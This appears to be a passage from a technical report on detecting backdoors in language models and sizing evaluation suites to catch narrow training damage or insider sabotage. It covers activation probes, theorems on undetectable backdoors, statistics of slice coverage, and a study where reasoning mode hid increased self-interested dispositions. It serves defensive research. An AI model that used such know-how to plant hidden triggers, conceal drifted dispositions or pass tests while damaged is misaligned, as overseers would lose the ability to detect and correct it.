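An active backdoor may also be recognizable from the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that changed language after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity down into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and some features that responded to it did not control the change of language.

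Detecting triggered behaviour does not always require knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of the probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger.

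The backdoors in those experiments were planted deliberately, and others may not produce such a clear signal. A probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it beforehand. Suppose a probe catches every request with a trigger but wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one request in a million has a trigger, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

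Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by requiring a person to approve risky ones. This works for any trigger, provided the check recognizes the command as dangerous.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these searches have mathematical limits. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains two theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues about efficient tests, meaning tests whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

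The more general theorem applies to a tester who can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the weights. In this setting, someone who controls training can plant a backdoor in any type of model so that no efficient test can distinguish the model from a clean one. The proof uses digital signatures. Roughly, the trigger must contain a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a tester who found a working trigger would have forged a signature. The theorem therefore assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, as most internet security does.

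The other theorem holds even if the tester can see all the weights and the training data. It covers a much simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features, and assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard to solve efficiently. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only to networks with a single layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution. Pretrained models don't meet these conditions. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models, but only with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

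Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, have since proved a stronger result for a large class of deep networks. The backdoored and clean models are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart from their weights. This is a different kind of backdoor, which lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Proving such a theorem for networks trained in the ordinary way would probably require a mathematical description of how their weights are distributed, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls this an open problem.

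The theorems also assume that the attacker can construct the weights, as a malicious insider might. An outsider who can only plant documents has to rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this makes the backdoor easier to find. If training can teach a model to recognize the trigger, someone with access to the weights should be able to reconstruct it. Khilar's results on ordinary backdoors fit this argument, but they come from small models.

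The theorems concern a tester who has to judge a finished model. A company checking its own run can also replay the training exactly, as described earlier. This would expose weights that an insider had altered, but not poisoned documents used in both runs.

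## Deciding how much an evaluation suite must cover

Any of these tests can miss damage if it has too few items, or none, on the affected slice. So when a model passes every test, a reviewer needs to know where the tests could have found damage. Coverage measures this as the share of important slices for which the suite has enough items to detect a stated degradation.

To calculate it, the reviewer lists the slices and decides, for each one, how large a drop must not go unnoticed. The formula from the section on tasks then gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of finding that drop. Turned around, it gives the chance for the items that the suite already has. If δ is the drop, *n* the number of items and *f* the share of flips,

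chance of finding the drop ≈ Φ(δ × √(*n* ÷ *f*) − 1.96)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. Here is an invented suite with five slices.

| Slice | Drop to be found | Flips | Items needed | Items in the suite | Chance of finding the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long addition | 5 points | 10% | 314 | 5,000 | over 99% |
| Drug doses | 5 points | 10% | 314 | 250 | 71% |
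| Reading Icelandic | 10 points | 20% | 157 | 100 | 61% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 5 points | 10% | 314 | 35 | 15% |
| Contract law | 10 points | 20% | 157 | 0 | 0% |

Four of the five slices have tests, but only long addition reaches 80%, so coverage is one slice in five, or 20%. The total of 5,385 items is a poor measure of coverage, because more than nine-tenths of them are additions that a program can generate with almost no effort. The calculation excludes secret triggers, because the 3/*n* bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

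### Combinations of subjects, languages and skills

The number of slices grows quickly. Suppose a model has to work in 50 subjects and 40 languages and needs 20 skills, such as summarizing or arithmetic, which makes 50 × 40 × 20 = 40,000 combinations. If 20% of the answers flip, 100 items are enough to detect a drop of 12.5 points. At 100 items per combination, the suite would need 4 million items.

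An evaluation suite needs far fewer items if it doesn't have to test every combination of subject, language and skill, because each item counts towards coverage of all three.

| What gets at least 100 items | Number of slices | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every subject, every language and every skill | 110 | 5,000 |
| Every pair, such as medicine in Icelandic | 3,800 | 200,000 |
| Every combination of all three | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

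The total number of items needed depends on the grouping with the most categories. Each item counts toward a subject, a language and a skill, so 5,000 items spread evenly provide 100 for each of the 50 subjects, 125 for each of the 40 languages and 250 for each of the 20 skills. If the suite must cover pairs, the total depends on the 2,000 combinations of subject and language.

The smallest suite would miss damage confined to medicine in Icelandic. It has only two or three such items, so a 50-point drop on them lowers the Icelandic score by about 1 point. The suite of pairs would find this damage easily, but it would probably miss a fault that affects only arithmetic in Icelandic medical texts. If the tester spreads the 200,000 items evenly, each combination of subject, language and skill gets five, and a 50-point drop on those five lowers the score for Icelandic medicine by 2.5 points. The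 tester could instead test only one skill for each pair of subject and language, but then 2,000 combinations get 100 items each and the other 38,000 get none.

There is some evidence that models can handle alterations to a test one at a time but fail when they are combined. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked models questions about photographs and altered the photograph, the question or both, for example by blurring one and adding typing errors to the other. Among the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under all 40 single alterations, the models failed 26–29% under at least one of 400 combined alterations, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, so chance explains little of this.

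They also asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question. Tests chosen to include every pair of settings found 53–57%. Running the strongest alterations first found 65–68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. Blurred photographs are very different from training faults, so I wouldn't apply these percentages to training faults, but a suite that covers every pair of settings can evidently miss a large share of the failures.

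### False alarms

More slices also mean more false alarms. If a tester compares a healthy model with a reference on 500 slices at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 slices will show a significant difference by chance, and the healthy model will look worse on around half of those.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each slice is then tested at the 0.01% level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.89 standard errors. Keeping an 80% chance of finding real damage takes (3.89 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 2.9 times as many items. A slice that needed 100 items then needs about 285, and the whole suite grows from 50,000 items to about 143,000.

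The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the slices that the tester reports. The tester ranks the slices from smallest to largest *p*-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. The tester then finds the largest rank *k* at which the *p*-value is no more than *k* × *q* ÷ 500, where *q* is the accepted false discovery rate, and reports the first *k* slices.

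With *q* at 10%, a single damaged slice has to reach a *p*-value of 0.0002, or 3.7 standard errors, which is almost as demanding as Bonferroni. If 20 slices are damaged, the twentieth only has to reach 0.004, or 2.9 standard errors. The method helps when a fault has harmed many slices, but it helps very little in detecting the narrowest damage.

### A broad screen and then fresh items

A tester can save more by working in two stages:

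1. Give every slice 100 items and flag each one whose score falls by more than 1.28 standard errors. About 50 healthy slices will fail this lenient test by chance, but a slice with a true drop of 12.5 points will be flagged about 93% of the time.
2. Give each flagged slice about 270 new items and apply the Bonferroni correction for 51 comparisons, which sets the threshold at 3.3 standard errors. The damaged slice then has a 90% chance of being confirmed.

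This takes about 64,000 items instead of 143,000 and finds the damage 84% of the time. The second stage must use new items, because if the tester counted the same answers again, the chance errors that got a healthy slice flagged would count against it twice.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how much the second stage reduces false reports. They shuffled a model's errors to remove any real pattern, then searched for kinds of question with unusual error rates. With the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the chance of at least one false report was 5–7% after the first stage and about 1.5% after the second, which checked the findings on separate examples.

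The same experiments show that real differences are easy to miss with small samples. With 55 to 80 examples in each stage, the screening method that Repantis and colleagues propose confirmed a real 15-point difference in fewer than 10% of simulations. The confirmation rate reached 80% only for differences of about 36 points or more.

Fresh items matter even more when a language model does the searching. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, and 40–95% of the reported patterns were false. When they kept half of the queries for testing the proposed patterns, the false share fell to around their 10% target, but they also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

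Their test uses e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when there is no real effect. A tester can multiply the e-values from successive batches of questions, so they can keep testing a suspicious slice without invalidating the result. Reporting five patterns out of 50 at a false discovery rate of 10% requires each of the five to have an e-value of at least 50 ÷ (5 × 0.1), or 100.

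### Slices that nobody listed

All of this assumes that somebody thought of the damaged slice. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes unlabelled groups of cases on which a model does much worse than its overall score suggests, and reports differences of up to 20%.

In their clearest example, a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the model was worst at finding the patients who still needed treatment.

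Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. An expert can label the test cases in more detail, but this takes a lot of work and finds only groups the expert thinks of. Someone can look for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how the team noticed the drains, but may easily miss a rare group. A program can also cluster similar cases and compare their error rates. In the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. In bone X-rays, the same program barely separated the known groups.

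Later clustering methods work better. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added artificial marks to X-rays to create hidden groups that they knew in advance, and their method recovered those groups. On real chest X-rays, it repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were at about 90%. Sorting the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex had not revealed these low-accuracy groups.

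For language models, the useful groups are often skills, and a question's wording may not show which skills answering it requires. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a worked solution to each of 46,000 benchmark questions and name the skill used in every step. Human checkers judged about 96% of a sample of these labels relevant. Three leading models of the time had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

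The solutions produced about 128,000 different skill labels, but only 278 of them had at least 100 questions. Many labels are near-duplicates or extremely specific, so fewer distinct skills lack questions than these counts suggest. Even so, a dozen benchmarks together had enough questions to test only a few hundred skills.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for weaknesses at many levels of specificity instead of choosing one. It labels the ability that each question tests, clusters similar labels, and repeatedly splits the clusters into a tree running from broad abilities to single questions. It then tests each branch for accuracy below a chosen level. It reports a branch only if all the sufficiently large branches directly beneath it also fall below that level, so a weakness in abstract algebra isn't reported as a weakness in algebra as a whole. On competition mathematics,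 GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% at counting combinations and 49.1% at geometry problems that need trigonometry.

EvalTree makes no correction for the number of branches it tests, so a reviewer should confirm its findings on new questions. Low accuracy may also mean that a topic is hard. To look for damage, I would test whether the model has lost more correct answers than it has gained in each branch, compared with a reference run.

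These methods only regroup questions that a tester already has. If a suite contains no Icelandic, clustering will not produce an Icelandic branch. New slices have to come from outside the suite, for instance from users' requests and complaints. Somebody then has to decide which errors belong together, though perhaps not for every error. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) identified groups of errors in toxic comment detection using 2–10% of the available labels in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*.

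### What a claim of no degradation requires

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because a small enough test will miss a real difference. Anyone who claims that a model is undamaged should state the largest acceptable difference in advance, then show that the true difference is smaller. Singh audited 16 public claims of equivalence, all about compressed models, and none had stated such a margin.

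The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the models equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin. With a margin of ±2 points, an interval from −1.6 to +0.9 passes. An interval from −2.4 to +1.1 fails, even though it includes zero and the difference would not be significant in a conventional test.

At the median flip rate of 12% in Singh's collection, Singh calculates that a margin of ±2 points takes 1,855 questions for an 80% chance of passing when the models are truly equal. This looks too low to me. The formula allows for the interval overshooting the margin at one end, but it can overshoot at either, and with 1,855 questions the chance of passing is only about 60%. For 80%, the number of questions is

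*n* ≈ 8.56 × *f* ÷ *m*²

where *m* is the margin, which gives about 2,570. By the same formula, a slice with 100 items and 20% flips can support a claim of equivalence only to within about 13 points. A claim that all 500 slices are undamaged is harder still, because every one of them has to pass. For an 80% chance of that, each slice needs about three times as many items again.

The measuring procedure also needs checking. Kaplan (2026) checked one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a study of ways to make models cheaper to run. A judge model rated answers from 1 to 7, and Kaplan fixed a margin of 0.3 points before the experiment. The study included comparisons in which the true difference had to be zero. One compared two sets of answers from the same unmodified model. Another tested a strict form of speculative decoding (the method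 described earlier that uses a small drafting model), which provably leaves the large model's output unchanged apart from rounding. During development, this comparison exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

For a pretraining run, the natural equivalent is to compare two healthy runs with different seeds. If the suite flags damage in either run more often than its stated false-alarm rate, its thresholds are too low.

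### An instrument for drift in dispositions

Kaplan (2026) applied the same design to behaviour in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as accepting shutdown or turning down power that a task doesn't need. Kaplan fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The models then answered 30 questions about each of two dispositions, with each question worded six ways, and responded to 35 harmful requests.

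When Kaplan compared two sets of the same model's answers on self-interest, the confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about as often as chance predicts. The test could detect drifts of roughly 3 to 11 points on the two dispositions, but only larger drifts, of 11 to 23 points, on the harmful requests. In a preliminary run that covered seven dispositions, the overall score did not change, although self-interested behaviour had clearly increased.

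The most useful result for planning a suite is that turning reasoning on can hide a degradation. One model that can reason before it answers was trained on data that was 75% harmful. With reasoning on, it gave the self-interested answer at a rate within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points worse. A tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have certified a model that had changed a great deal. A suite therefore needs to test each combination of subject, language and skill with reasoning on and off, which doubles the number of combinations.

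Kaplan did not set an equivalence margin for these dispositions before measuring them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls limits calculated afterwards from the data "exclusion bounds". They rule out effects larger than the bounds, but they don't establish that effects within the bounds are too small to matter.

### Planting damage to test the suite

The harmful medical answers were a planted degradation, meaning damage of a known kind and size. Planting several kinds is the most direct way to find out what a suite would catch. A team could take healthy checkpoints of a small model and train each one further with a single fault, such as a missing subject, a few corrupted rows in the embedding table, or web pages stripped of þ and ð. The team would then mix these with undamaged models and give them all to testers who don't know which are damaged.

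The number of planted faults limits how precisely the exercise can estimate the detection rate. If the testers find 18 out of 20, the estimated rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Someone other than the suite's designer should choose the faults, because designers will tend to plant damage they already have tests for.

Simulating damage in the scores takes less compute than damaging a model. To compare EvalTree with other methods, Zeng and colleagues generated artificial results for a hypothetical model with known weaknesses. This checks the statistics and the grouping of questions, but it can't show whether real damage would change a model's scores on those questions.

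Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Software engineers have long planted bugs to judge their tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found that, for tests written by language models, success at catching planted bugs correlated at most moderately with success at catching real ones. I would treat a high detection rate for planted faults as encouraging, and a low one as a good reason not to trust the suite when it finds no problems.

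### Choosing what to test, and when

Writing 4 million items is impractical, so the reviewer has to set priorities. A sensible first criterion is how much harm damage to each slice would do. The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the drop to be detected, so requiring high sensitivity in only a few slices greatly reduces the total. At a 10% flip rate, and before any correction for false alarms, detecting a 5-point drop in all 500 slices takes 157,000 items. Detecting a 5-point drop in the 20 most dangerous slices and a 12.5-point drop in the rest takes about 30,000.

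How much people use a slice also matters, and its share of the training data is a poor guide to its use. A language with 0.1% of the training tokens may account for a much larger share of requests.

If sabotage is a concern, the reviewer should also ask how easily someone could target the slice. Medicine was fairly easy to remove because a classifier could find the medical tokens. The learned order in the photograph experiment suggests that past failures are a good guide to accidental damage, but a saboteur can avoid the places where earlier models failed.

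Frequent testing brings back the problem of false alarms. Testing 500 slices at 20 checkpoints makes 10,000 comparisons, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to about 4.6 standard errors. It seems sensible to measure slice losses at every checkpoint, since that takes little compute, and to run the task screen after a change that could have caused damage. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends that finished products have a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. In pretraining, the corresponding changes are a new data mix, a new kernel or a move to other machines. The final model needs the full suite regardless, because a fault can appear in the last week of training.

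Some tests should stay secret, because an insider who knows the whole suite can try out a change and keep it only if every score holds up. Suppose an outside group secretly picks 2,000 of the 40,000 combinations at random and tests them thoroughly. If sabotage damages one combination, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If it damages 50, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Secret tests are a reasonable defence against moderately broad sabotage but a poor one against the narrowest kind. They also lose their value once the insider sees the results item by item, so the group needs a new sample each time.

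### An actual suite

OlmoBaseEval, which the Allen Institute for AI built while developing its Olmo 3 models, is a good example of careful current practice. It has 43 tasks, more than four times as many as the suite for the previous Olmo models. The developers used 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models to help group tasks that ranked the models similarly. The groups cover science questions, other multiple-choice questions, short written answers, mathematics and two kinds of programming.

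The suite covers little of the calculated requirement because its tasks are almost entirely in English or programming languages. Even if it tested all 50 subjects with all 20 skills in English, it would cover only 1,000 of the 40,000 combinations (2.5%) and 1,070 of the 3,800 pairs (28%). The comparison is partly unfair, because the developers kept only English web pages for training. A model meant only for English would need a suite with 1,000 combinations and 100,000 items.

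The suite also has a different purpose. The developers use it to choose between training recipes, so they want scores with little noise. They dropped some tasks, such as a set of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to swing between mostly yes and mostly no. They also removed CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program will do, from the programming average because it was too noisy, although they considered the ability relevant and unique. Excluding noisy tests makes sense for comparing recipes, but for finding narrow damage, a noisy test of a unique ability is worth keeping, with more items or repeated attempts to reduce the noise.

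Olmo 3's developers did not run four held-out benchmarks on the model until its release. This guards against tuning the model to the tests, but it offers less protection against an insider, who could download the public benchmarks and run them privately.

The scores in *Olmo 3* show how an average can dilute a large drop on one test. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 53.8% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while its predecessor of the same size scored 62.2%. The science average that includes MedQA fell only from 75.3% to 74.5%, mainly because the model improved by 6 points on the science subjects of MMLU. The two models learned from different data, so the drop is not evidence of a fault, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2 points on the same test. But a reviewer who had set a 5-point limit on drops in medicine would have had to investigate, even though the average showed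 nothing unusual.
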